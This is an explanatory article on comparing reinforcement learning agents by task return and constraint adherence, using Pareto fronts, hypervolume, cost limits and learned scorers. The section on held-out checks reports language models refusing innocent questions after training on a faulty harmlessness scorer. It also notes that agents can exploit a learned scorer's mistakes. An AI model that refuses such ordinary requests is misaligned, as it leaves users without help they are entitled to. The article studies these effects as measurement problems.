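# Comparing agents on task return and adherence to a behavioural constraint with Pareto fronts and hypervolume

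## Return, adherence and the front between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers often also want the agent to do its task in a particular manner or within certain limits, which can conflict with collecting reward. Suppose a simulated humanoid robot earns reward for moving fast across a flat plane, but its user wants it to crawl. Crawling is slower than running, so the robot gives up reward whenever it crawls. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026) count this kind of conflict among the three main challenges in training agents to follow a chosen style, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*. It also arises outside robotics. A driving agent may earn reward for staying in its lane and lose reward for coming too close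 to an obstacle ahead, and sometimes it cannot do well on both.

To compare agents on return and adherence, researchers usually run each agent at several trade-offs between the two, plot the results, and summarise each agent's plot with one number, the hypervolume.

### Policy, return and adherence

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which sets the probability of each available action in each situation. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. At every step the agent receives a number called the reward. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, averaged over many episodes because chance can affect both the policy and the environment, and two episodes under one policy rarely give the same total. Many formal definitions also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t for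 some number γ below 1, so a published "return" is not always a plain sum.

A behavioural constraint is a requirement on how the agent acts, separate from how well it does the task. It may be a movement style, a safety budget or a moral rule. Adherence is a score for how closely the agent follows the constraint, where higher is better.

Petitbois and colleagues use a short function that labels each timestep based on a window of movement around it, for instance "low" or "high" for the height of the humanoid's head. Adherence to "low" is the share of timesteps with that label, so a humanoid that keeps its head low for 830 timesteps out of 1,000 has an adherence of 83 per cent. This score does not measure speed, and a humanoid that lay motionless on the ground could reach 100 per cent. A humanoid that ignores the request to stay low and sprints may still collect a great deal of reward, because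 return does not measure adherence.

A controllable agent is one whose behaviour a user can change through an input, such as a weight on each requirement, a cost limit or a style label. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with an agent that plays Tetris in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They split the weight equally between dropping pieces quickly and making combos for the first half of a 1,000-step game, then moved all of it to rotating pieces. The agent began to rotate pieces noticeably more often after a small delay, without retraining.

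Some methods set the balance between return and adherence through an input at run time. Others fix the balance before training and train a separate policy for each one. In both cases, a "trade-off setting" is one value of whatever sets the balance.

### Why one number per agent is not enough

Two agents can be ranked by combining return and adherence into one weighted score, but the weights are hard to choose. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) gives the example of a traffic signal. One way of running the signal delays each vehicle by 10 minutes and scores 9 out of 10 for safety; another delays each vehicle by 8 minutes and scores 7. If delay counts as negative and has a weight of 0.3, and safety has a weight of 0.7, the totals are 3.3 and 2.5, so the first way ranks higher. If the weights are swapped, the totals are −4.3 and −3.5, so the second ranks higher. The right weights depend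 on the preferences of the person choosing, and a researcher who publishes an algorithm seldom knows who that person will be.

A controllable agent has no single result to report. The humanoid gets one pair of scores when its user asks mainly for speed and a different pair when its user asks mainly for crawling. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several objectives from people's stated preferences, therefore evaluates the whole set of policies that an agent recovers.

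### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Some results can be compared without weighting return against adherence. One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. In symbols, a result with return r and adherence a dominates one with return r′ and adherence a′ when r ≥ r′ and a ≥ a′, with at least one inequality strict.

Here are five invented results for the humanoid, with return rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

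| Policy | Return | Adherence (%) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 95 | none |
| B | 50 | 80 | none |
| C | 50 | 60 | B |
| D | 70 | 40 | none |
| E | 90 | 10 | none |

B dominates C because it collects the same return and crawls for more of the time. Every other pair in the table is incomparable, meaning that each result beats the other on one measure. For example, A crawls far more than C but collects less return, and D collects more return than C but crawls less.

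The Pareto front of a set of results contains every result that no other result in the set dominates. Here it consists of A, B, D and E. With return on the horizontal axis and adherence on the vertical, these four points run from the upper left to the lower right, and C is directly below B.

Looking only at the front requires a mild assumption, that every user prefers more return to less and more adherence to less. Such a user could take B instead of C and lose nothing. Röpke notes that this holds in general, however the user ranks the two measures against each other, which is why the front is useful when nobody knows the user's preferences. Choosing between A and E still depends on those preferences.

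A front of this sort is built only from the results obtained so far, and better policies may exist. Researchers often know the true front for small test problems, but generally not for simulated robots. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a survey by Hayes and colleagues, lists the true front as unknown for all seven of the simulated-robot benchmarks in its table. Comparing two agents on such a task therefore means comparing two approximations, with no known true front to check them against.

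### Hypervolume as a shaded area

If every point on one agent's front is dominated by some point on the other's, the other agent is better. But the fronts often cross, because one agent does better when the user wants mostly crawling and the other does better when the user wants mostly speed. Dominance alone can't rank the agents in that case. Hypervolume can, because it reduces each front to a single number, the area it dominates.

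In the plot of the five policies, the bottom left-hand corner represents a poor result, with no return and no adherence, and serves as the reference point. Each point on the front forms a rectangle with the reference point at the opposite corner. A's rectangle is tall and narrow, E's is wide and low, and those of B and D come in between. Together, the four rectangles cover a region with a staircase outline that descends from left to right. The area of this region, counting any overlap once, is the hypervolume, and it depends on where the researcher puts the reference point. With three measures, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume, hence the name.

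C's rectangle lies inside B's, so C adds no area. The staircase grows if a policy on the front improves or if a new policy fills a notch between steps. For example, a policy with return 60 and adherence 60 dominates neither B nor D, but it adds a block ten units wide and twenty high in the corner between them. A large area can therefore come from good results or from varied ones, and readers cannot tell which from the area alone.

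### From evolutionary search to reinforcement learning

The measure dates from 1998, when Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele used it to compare evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and improve it by selection, recombination and random variation. A population can hold many trade-offs at once. Most earlier comparisons of these algorithms were qualitative. In a longer article, *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (1999), they tested four existing algorithms and a new one of their own on nine versions of the knapsack problem, in which the solver must choose the most profitable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each version had two, three or four knapsacks, and the profit from each knapsack was a separate objective. They ran every algorithm thirty times on each version to limit the influence of chance.

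They called the measure the "size of the space covered". They warned that the area could overrate certain solutions, depending on the shape of the front, so they paired it with a second measure, coverage, which is the share of one algorithm's results that the other algorithm's results dominate or equal. Coverage can show that one set of results dominates another, but not by how much. The area can be calculated for each algorithm separately, but a difference in area doesn't show whether one set dominates the other.

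Reinforcement learning researchers began using hypervolume about a decade later. In 2011, researchers proposed common evaluation methods for agents with several objectives, along with a suite of test problems with known Pareto fronts. Two years later, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé also used hypervolume in the learning process itself, in *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent keeps a list of the estimated returns of the actions it has already taken in the episode. Before each new action, it calculates the hypervolume that would result from adding each candidate action's estimates to the list, and it normally picks the candidate with the largest result. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) report in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* that Wang and Sebag built a related idea into tree search, also in 2013.

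Van Moffaert and her or his colleagues also used hypervolume to grade the outcome.

On Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem that trades off a treasure's value against the time it takes to reach it, Van Moffaert and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 1,040 for their method and 762 for an agent that used a weighted sum of the two objectives. The weighted-sum agent scored lower because it found only the quickest treasure, worth 1, and the richest, worth 124, and none of the compromises between them. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, which also used hypervolume to guide its choices.

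*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) describes hypervolume as commonly used to evaluate multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithms, and De las Heras Molins and colleagues call it arguably the most commonly reported metric in the field. Recent papers often report a second measure alongside it. For example, *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds expected utility, the average value a user gets from an agent over an assumed range of preferences.

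Hypervolume is popular because a set of results that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. According to *LEMUR*, it is the only common metric with this guarantee.

### The question a larger hypervolume raises

If one front dominates another, it is guaranteed to have the larger hypervolume. Researchers usually need to reason in the other direction, from the larger hypervolume to a conclusion about the agents. Petitbois and colleagues, for example, report hypervolumes 41 to 163 per cent larger than those of an earlier method, and conclude that their agent achieves a better overall trade-off between task and style.

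An increase in hypervolume does not necessarily bring a matching gain for the user. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* follows a set of policies through training in a worked example about a dam that must supply water without causing floods. At the seventh round, the set's expected utility almost doubled, while its hypervolume rose by only 30 per cent. The expected utility was calculated for users who weigh the two objectives in a simple sum, with all weights equally likely, and would have been different for other users. A larger hypervolume also does not necessarily mean that the agent responds to its user at all. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that agents with no input for the user's preference could score higher than one that had it.

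## Measuring adherence, and deciding whether it is a goal or a limit

The hypervolume of a front depends on each point's two scores, return and adherence. The task's reward function already defines return, but researchers have to choose how to define adherence, and their choice can change which agent ranks higher. They also have to decide whether more adherence is always better or whether the agent only has to stay within a limit.

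### Four ways to score adherence

The simplest score is the share of timesteps that carry the requested label, as in the humanoid experiments of Petitbois and colleagues. This score does not reflect the size of a miss. If "low" means that the head is less than one metre from the ground, a timestep with the head at 1.01 metres counts against the agent as much as one at 1.60 metres. The score also does not reflect how the lapses are spread out. Over 1,000 timesteps, a humanoid that stands up once for 170 timesteps and one that bobs up 170 times for one timestep each both score 83 per cent.

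Safety researchers mostly measure adherence by cumulative cost. At each timestep t, the environment issues a cost cₜ as well as a reward, and the cost of the episode is the sum C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, for example, the agent incurs cost for events such as collisions and leaving the road (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The researcher sets a budget, κ, for the whole episode. The normalised cost is C/κ, and a value of 1 or less means that the agent kept within its budget. A higher cost means lower adherence, so an adherence axis needs the sign reversed, for instance by plotting −C.

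A sum lets small harms add up to a large one. If a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 10, ten scrapes count the same as a crash, whether or not anyone would agree. A sum also says little about particular moments. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, contrast limits on expected cumulative cost with safety at every state. They use a function h(s) that is positive when state s violates the constraint, and define

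V(s) = min over policies of the largest h along the path from s.

If V(s) is zero or less, the state is feasible, meaning that some policy can avoid every violation from there on. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop in time is in an infeasible state before it hits anything, while its cumulative cost is still zero.

A third option is to list forbidden acts and count them, as the MACHIAVELLI text games do for unethical behaviour. This is the same as a cumulative cost of 1 per violation, usually without a budget. Counts are easy to understand, but they cover only the listed acts, and a petty lie and a murder each add one. They also depend on how long the agent runs. An agent that commits 4 violations and fails after 50 steps has a lower count than one that commits 10 in 500 steps, but four times as many violations per step.

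Some constraints, such as the requirement that a chatbot's answers be harmless, are hard to put into a list or a formula. Researchers can instead train a model on human judgements or examples of good behaviour and use its output as the adherence score, but the model's mistakes then carry over into the score. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, consider agents that see experts perform a task safely but never see the costs. They criticise an earlier approach that trains a discriminator to estimate the probability that each step belongs to the experts' behaviour, then multiplies these probabilities over the episode. If 999 steps score 1 and one scores 0.05, the product is 0.05, so a single unfamiliar step can give the whole episode a low score. Long episodes can score low even without an unfamiliar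 step, since 1,000 steps at 0.999 each give a product of about 0.37.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also warn of the opposite error, where steps that score around 0.5 but earn a lot of reward can make an unsafe path look promising. They therefore assess safety step by step, which leaves the agent room to recover after a doubtful step. Either way, the discriminator measures how closely the agent resembles the experts, so a safe action that no expert took will still look unsafe.

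### Adherence as a goal or as a limit

If adherence is a goal, every improvement has some value, and a user may give up some adherence for enough extra return. A goal suits the crawling humanoid, whose user would presumably prefer 90 per cent crawling to 80. If adherence is a limit, the agent has to reach a threshold, and extra return can't make up for missing it. The agent gets no credit for adherence beyond the threshold.

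Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem with a limit in its usual form:

maximise E[R(τ)] over policies, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ.

Here τ is one episode, R(τ) and C(τ) are its total reward and cost, and E is the average over the episodes the policy produces. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two quantities have different roles. The cost limit restricts which behaviour is allowed, and the reward ranks the allowed behaviour.

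The two views can start from the same set of results. *LPPG-RL*, by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, points out that a researcher can treat safety cost as one more objective, and that safe reinforcement learning then amounts to selecting a policy on the Pareto front that satisfies the constraints. The paper itself studies a stricter arrangement, in which objectives have a fixed order of priority. For example, a car changing lanes should first avoid collisions, then keep to its lane, and then regulate its speed. At each level, the agent may choose only among policies that come within a small tolerance of the best achievable result on every more important objective. Under a limit of 10, an agent with a safety cost of 9 can pursue return without reducing its cost. If safety is the first priority instead, the agent has to reduce that cost as far as possible, even if it loses most of its return.

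Whether to treat adherence as a goal or a limit depends on what the user needs, and cannot be decided from a plot of results. A limit makes sense when there is a real threshold, such as a legal speed limit or the load a joint can bear. In benchmarks the thresholds are more arbitrary. Different papers use 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 on the same kind of task, and an agent that passes at one threshold may fail at another.

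### A larger hypervolume from outside the limit

A Pareto front treats adherence as a goal, so its hypervolume can include points that a user with a limit cannot use. For example, two hypothetical delivery robots, P and Q, each have three trade-off settings and a cost limit of 10 per episode.

| Setting | Cost | Return of P | Return of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Balanced | 10 | 60 | 60 |
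| Bold | 30 | 70 | 95 |

Let the reference point be a return of 0 and a cost of 50, and let adherence be 50 minus the cost. The three settings then have adherence 45, 40 and 20. Cutting the area under each staircase into vertical strips gives:

- P: 40 × 45 + 20 × 40 + 10 × 20 = 2,800
- Q: 40 × 45 + 20 × 40 + 35 × 20 = 3,300

Q's hypervolume is 18 per cent larger than P's, entirely because of the bold setting, which reaches three times the limit. A user who has to respect the limit gets a return of 60 from either robot. Hypervolume and best permitted return can even rank the robots in opposite orders. If Q collected 5 less return at both the cautious and the balanced setting, its hypervolume would be 3,175, still 13 per cent more than P's, but its best permitted return would be 55, against P's 60.

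The fitting comparison for this user is the best return among the points within the limit. Written as a function of the limit, it is

R*(κ) = the largest return among points with cost at most κ.

The hypervolume in this example is the area under R*(κ) as κ runs from 0 to 50. For P, R* is 0 for limits below 5, 40 from 5 to 10, 60 from 10 to 30, and 70 from 30 to 50, so the area is 200 + 1,200 + 1,400 = 2,800, as before. The hypervolume therefore gives every limit between 0 and 50 the same weight. That may be reasonable for somebody who has no idea what limit will apply, but most of the area is irrelevant to somebody who knows that the limit is 10.

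Moving the reference point to a cost of 10 only partly solves the problem. It removes the bold setting, but the balanced setting now lies exactly on the edge and adds no area either. P's hypervolume would be 40 × 5 = 200, all from the cautious setting, and P's best permitted return of 60 would not count.

### How papers score agents at stated limits

Much of the recent work with explicit limits is in offline safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and so does not have to make dangerous mistakes during training. Many of these papers use DSRL, a public benchmark of robot and driving tasks. Bai and colleagues explain that their results should be read by first finding the methods with an average normalised cost below 1, then comparing the returns of those methods. They treat further reductions in cost as secondary, because an overly cautious agent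 can achieve a low cost while getting little done. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same order, with a limit of 10 on every task.

The order matters a lot in practice. Chemingui and colleagues tested nine methods, including their own, O3SRL, at a limit of 5. These are the six with the highest returns on AntRun, in which a four-legged robot must run fast without breaking its speed and position limits.

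| Method | Normalised return | Normalised cost | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.70 | 1.66 | no |
| COptiDICE | 0.61 | 3.26 | no |
| BC-Safe | 0.56 | 1.15 | no |
| CAPS | 0.53 | 2.03 | no |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.27 | yes |
| O3SRL | 0.33 | 0.14 | yes |

The four methods with the highest returns exceeded the limit, so FISOR ranks first with the fifth-highest return. O3SRL comes second here, but it was the only method with an average cost within the limit on all eight tasks. On two of them, it had the highest return of the methods within the limit. Chemingui and colleagues also repeated some tests at looser limits. On BallRun, the return of O3SRL was 0.25 at a limit of 5, 0.26 at 20 and 0.53 at 40. A table like this gives a few points on the curve R*(κ), and these are more useful to a person with a known limit than the area under the curve.

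Over a whole benchmark, researchers often count the tasks a method passes and the tasks on which it has the highest return among the methods that pass. Chen and colleagues report 36 passes out of 38 tasks and the highest return on 21. Both counts are necessary because a method can pass by doing very little. In the MetaDrive results of Bai and colleagues, for example, CPQ has an average normalised cost of only 0.06, but its average normalised return is −0.06, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return in the recorded data.

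Some tasks have several objectives as well as a limit. *Scale-Invariant Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) defines dominance only among policies that meet every limit. It reports the hypervolume of the objectives in one column and the constraint values in others, with violations in red. In one task, a robot has to reach as many goals as possible and save energy while keeping its collision score at or below 0.025. LP3 had the largest hypervolume, 38.07, but its collision score of 0.035 exceeded the limit. CoMOGA, the method proposed in the paper, had a hypervolume of 36.28 and met the limit with a collision score of 0.022.

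The constraint columns can also be misleading. In a two-robot version, a third method, PD-MORL, kept both collision scores well under the limit, at 0.007 and 0.013, but its hypervolume was 0.

Kim and colleagues can leave the constraint off the axes and still measure a front, because two objectives remain. With one return and one constraint, only the return would remain, so agents would be compared on their best return within the limit.

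### What an average hides

All of these scores are averages over episodes, and very different agents can have the same average. Suppose one humanoid, asked to crawl, does so for half of every episode. Another crawls throughout half of its episodes and runs upright throughout the rest. Both have an adherence of 50 per cent.

The same thing happens with a cost limit. Suppose the limit is 10, and a steady robot has a cost of 10 in every episode. An erratic robot has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Both average 10, so both satisfy E[C(τ)] ≤ 10. Only the steady robot meets the stricter requirement that C(τ) ≤ 10 in every episode.

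Papers don't always keep the two requirements apart. Chen and colleagues limit average cost in their general problem statement, but then define an ideal distribution of episodes that excludes every episode over the limit. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) explicitly defines "within budget" as having a mean cost no greater than the budget.

A published table sometimes gives enough detail to show what an average hides. On the task DroneRun, Chemingui and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.68 for O3SRL, with a standard deviation of 1.18, over three training runs with different random seeds. Costs cannot be negative, so the only three values that fit both figures are roughly 0, 0 and 2.04. Two of the trained policies therefore had almost no cost, and the third had about twice the limit. The table counts the method as safe because the average is below the limit of 1, but a user who trained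 one policy might well have got the one that exceeded it.

Averaging over limits or tasks can also hide failures. Bai and colleagues average each score over three limits, so normalised costs of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.93, a pass, even though the agent broke one limit. They also average over groups of tasks. Their own method has an average normalised cost of 0.95 on the 17 tasks from the simulator Safety Gym, but exceeds 1 on four of them and reaches 2.46 on one. The method in *DexDICE* (2026) has an average cost below the limit in all three groups of tasks, but meets the limit on only 31 of the 38 tasks. Reporting each task separately, as both papers also do, avoids the problem of averaging over tasks.

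### The utility of the average and the average utility

Whether the steady and the erratic robot are equally good depends on how the user values results. Let u(r, c) be the value, or utility, that a user gets from a return r and a cost c. There are two ways to value an agent:

- the utility of its average result, u(E[R], E[C])
- the average utility of its results, E[u(R, C)]

The literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning calls these the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return.

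Suppose both robots collect a return of 60 in every episode, and an episode's utility to the user is its return if the cost is at most 10 and zero otherwise. Both robots average a return of 60 and a cost of 10, so the utility of the average result is 60 for each. The average utility is 60 for the steady robot but 54 for the erratic one, because one in ten of the erratic robot's episodes exceeds the cost limit and has zero utility.

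The gap disappears if the user subtracts cost from return. The steady robot is then worth 50 in every episode. The erratic robot is worth 60 in nine episodes and −40 in the tenth, which also averages 50. For any weighted sum of return and cost, it makes no difference whether the user averages over episodes before or after calculating the value. The order matters most when adherence is a limit, because a hard limit is not a weighted sum.

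An average can also make an agent look worse than it is. For example, a robot might have a return of 60 in every episode, with a cost of 0 in half of them and 40 in the other half. Its average cost is 20, twice the limit, so the utility of its average result is 0. But half of its episodes stay within the limit, so its average utility is 30.

The right method depends on the application. A company that runs a thousand robots and pays for their wear and tear cares about the total, and so about the average cost. A passenger in a self-driving car cares about what happens on that trip. The usual front plots average results, so it suits the company better. For the passenger, the researcher can instead plot adherence as the share of episodes that stay within the limit. The steady robot then scores 100 per cent and the erratic one 90 per cent. This requires a record of the cost of each episode, but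 no extra experiments.

### Learned scorers and the held-out check

A learned scorer can also overstate adherence if the agent trains on it. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including behaviour it rates highly by mistake. Testing the agent with the same scorer then counts that behaviour as adherence. One check is to score the same behaviour again with a held-out model, one not used in training.

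Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, did this for language models. In their main comparison, helpfulness stands for return and harmlessness for adherence. They trained a single model, based on LLaMA-2-7B, to follow weights given in its prompt, such as 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful. Their method, MAESTRO, shifts training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model gave only a list if all the weight was on helpfulness. It added advice to check local laws if the weights were equal, and refused to answer if all the weight was on harmlessness.

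Two reward models based on GPT-2 large, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, scored the responses during training and again in the main tests. Both were trained on human preference data and stayed fixed while the language model trained. Every method in the comparison used the same two reward models. The prompts came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues traced each two-objective front using eleven weightings.

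They also checked how far the two objectives conflict by taking responses from a model they had not optimised for either objective and counting how often the two scorers ranked a pair of responses in the same order. On BeaverTails the scorers agreed on 26 per cent of pairs, where unrelated scorers would agree on about half. According to these scorers, then, a response that did better on one objective usually did worse on the other, so there was a trade-off to plot.

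On BeaverTails, MAESTRO had an average hypervolume of 10.59 for harmlessness and helpfulness over five seeds. This was about 12 per cent higher than the runner-up, Bone Soups, which blends separately trained models and had 9.48. RiC had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods in the table, at 6.60. It learns from responses labelled with their reward scores, and the user asks for particular scores at run time.

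For the held-out check, Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with a different reward model for each objective. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets, so its lead was not just a product of the scorers it trained on. They plot the new fronts but give no new hypervolumes, so it is unclear how much of the 12 per cent remained. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RiC's training, which ties it closely to the scorers it learned to reproduce. But RiC was already last on BeaverTails under the original scorers, so its drop there did not change its rank.

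The check also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness scorer. With most of the weight on harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer rewarded these refusals but the held-out scorer penalised them, so the harmless half of every HH-RLHF front got worse on both axes under the new scorers. Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful, so refusing them is correct. All the methods had trained on the same faulty scorer, so comparing their hypervolumes under that scorer could not have revealed the problem.

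## Producing the points: trade-off settings, training and fair sampling

Once adherence has a score, the researcher needs a range of results from each agent, from those that favour return to those that favour adherence. The four common ways to produce this range differ in what a user can still change after training and in how much training each extra point requires.

### Separate policies at different weights

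The simplest way to produce a point is to choose a weight w between 0 and 1, replace the task reward with w × (task reward) + (1 − w) × (adherence reward), and train an ordinary agent on the result. Each weight needs its own training run, which gives one policy and one point. The policy does not take the weight as an input, so a user who wants a different balance needs a different policy.

The researcher can give users the whole collection of policies. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents C-MORL, a method for building such a collection. C-MORL first trains a few policies at fixed weights. It then picks the policies next to the widest gaps in the front and trains them further, improving one objective while keeping the others above a set fraction of their previous values. For new weights, the user gets the stored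 policy with the highest weighted score. This takes no retraining, but the user is limited to trade-offs already in the collection.

### One policy that takes the weights as input

A single policy can also learn to behave differently at different weights. The Tetris agent of de las Heras Molins and colleagues works this way. Its training method, MOPPO, extends the widely used algorithm PPO to several objectives:

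1. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a set of weights at random.
2. The policy receives the weights along with the state of the game, and acts.
3. A second network, the critic, predicts the future return on each objective separately.
4. The program calculates an advantage for each objective, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted.
5. It multiplies the advantages by the weights and adds them up. A positive total makes the action more likely at those weights, and a negative total makes it less likely.

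Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 on return and −5 on adherence. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 1.6 − 1.0 = +0.6, so the policy learns to take the action more often. With equal weights, the total is 1.0 − 2.5 = −1.5, so it learns to take the action less often. (Some methods combine the advantages through a gate instead of a sum, and others blend two finished policies at run time.)

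The user can change the weights at any time, as in the Tetris demonstration, and each extra point needs only some test episodes. However, one network has to learn many behaviours. In the tests of de las Heras Molins and colleagues, MOPPO produced more varied results than ordinary PPO, but the individual PPO results tended to be better. Liu and colleagues, who favour stored policies, warn that a policy with weights as input may give dominated results at weights it did not train on.

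### A policy that takes a target return and a cost limit

When an agent learns from recorded data, the user can ask for a particular return and cost instead of setting weights. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer to predict the next action in recorded episodes. The transformer's inputs include the reward and the cost still to come. During training, these come from the rest of the recording, and at run time the user supplies the starting values. If the user asks for a return of 80 and a cost of 10, and the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the targets for the next step are 78 and 9.

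The user can change both targets without retraining, but can also request an impossible combination. If no recorded episode with a cost of 10 or less has a return above 60, an agent asked for a return of 80 at a cost of 10 might exceed the cost to reach that return, or stay within the cost and fall short. To give the cost priority, Liu, Guo and colleagues take the best recorded episode within the limit, label it with the impossible request, and add it to the training data. The agent then learns to respond to such requests with the best safe behaviour on record. With a limit of 10, the agent's average cost was within the limit on all five test tasks when the training data included the relabelled episodes, and over it on all five when it didn't. Relabelling doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit, though. This method is CDT, which exceeded a limit of 5 on AntRun in the tests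 by Chemingui and colleagues.

Bai and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gap between the requested return and cost and those the agent achieves. The bound grows with 1/α, where α measures how often the recorded behaviour produced the requested pair. Most users want a high return at a low cost, but that combination may be rare in the data, which would make the agent least reliable on the part of the front they care about most.

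Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) drop the target return in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent receives only a cost limit and learns to collect as much reward as it can within that limit. They gather data at a few limits and train the agent to work at others too, so a car, for example, could have one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. Testing the agent at several limits directly gives points on the curve R*(κ), the best return within each limit κ.

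### A language model that takes a preference vector

Like MAESTRO, the language model MOC reads the weights in its prompt. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained it on eleven pairs of weights, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 in steps of 0.1. They trained it to raise the weighted sum of the rewards and to keep the average reward on each objective numerically close to its weight, with a penalty if the gap exceeds a tolerance. The penalty also applies when the average reward is too far above the weight, even though a higher reward could only enlarge the hypervolume. They accept this because they want outputs that match the user's request, and the highest reward is not always the best match.

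The user can change the weights with every prompt. The model also handled four sets of weights that were not in its training, with no obvious loss of quality. The methods He and colleagues compare it with include MORLHF and Rewarded Soups. MORLHF trains a separate model for each weighting, so its user cannot adjust a finished model. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters in the proportions the user asks for.

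### What weighted sums miss

Many of these methods rely on a weighted sum, which cannot find every point on every front. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example with three options, which could be three ways for the humanoid to move:

| Policy | Return | Adherence | Score, 0.9 on return | Score, equal weights | Score, 0.1 on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
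| Sprint | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Stoop | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Crawl | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

No policy dominates another, so all three are on the front. But stooping has a weighted sum of 1 at every weight, and the better of the other two always has at least 1.5. An agent that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never stoop, however many weights the researcher tries. On a plot, the straight line from sprint to crawl passes through (1.5, 1.5), and stoop lies below it, where the front curves inward. If stooping scored 2 on both measures, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum whenever the weight on return was between one third and two thirds.

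The same problem explains why the weighted-sum agent in Deep Sea Treasure found only the treasure that was quickest to reach and the richest one. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) repeats the test on a version with an inward-curving front. The weighted sum did not recover the whole front, even with eleven weightings.

One remedy is to change the formula to Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. If the ideal is (3, 3) and the weights are equal, sprint and crawl each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Stoop's is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the method selects it. Chebyshev scalarisation did better in the Deep Sea Treasure test but still missed some solutions.

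Another remedy is to set a minimum adherence and choose the policy with the highest return among those that meet it. With a minimum of 1, that policy is stoop. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) build a whole front this way. They start with the best policy for each objective alone, then repeatedly choose a pair of minimum scores and search for a policy that beats both. If they find one, they add it to the front, and otherwise they rule out the region above those minimums.

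Whether the true front curves inward depends on whether policies may be stochastic, meaning they can choose actions at random, or must be deterministic. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that random choice can produce average results that no deterministic policy reaches. These results fill in the parts of the front that would otherwise curve inward. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be stochastic, but may miss some if they must be deterministic. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same reasoning to defend weighted sums.

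That defence is weaker in practice, because training may not settle on a point even if it can find it. If the front is a straight line, all its points score the same at one weight, and one of the ends scores highest at every other weight, so a middle point never scores higher than both ends. He and colleagues trained weighted-sum agents on a small task in which a fisherman can fish or gather wood. Across nine weightings from 0.1 to 0.9, one objective often crowded out the other. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier study of multi-objective PPO, lists its methods' inability to recover inward-curving regions as a limitation.

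### Mixing two policies at random

A researcher who has two policies can reach any average on the straight line between them without more training. Before each episode, a program picks the first policy with probability p and the second otherwise, and follows it to the end. The average result is

p × (result of the first) + (1 − p) × (result of the second).

A fair coin that chooses between sprint and crawl gives an average of (1.5, 1.5), which dominates stoop.

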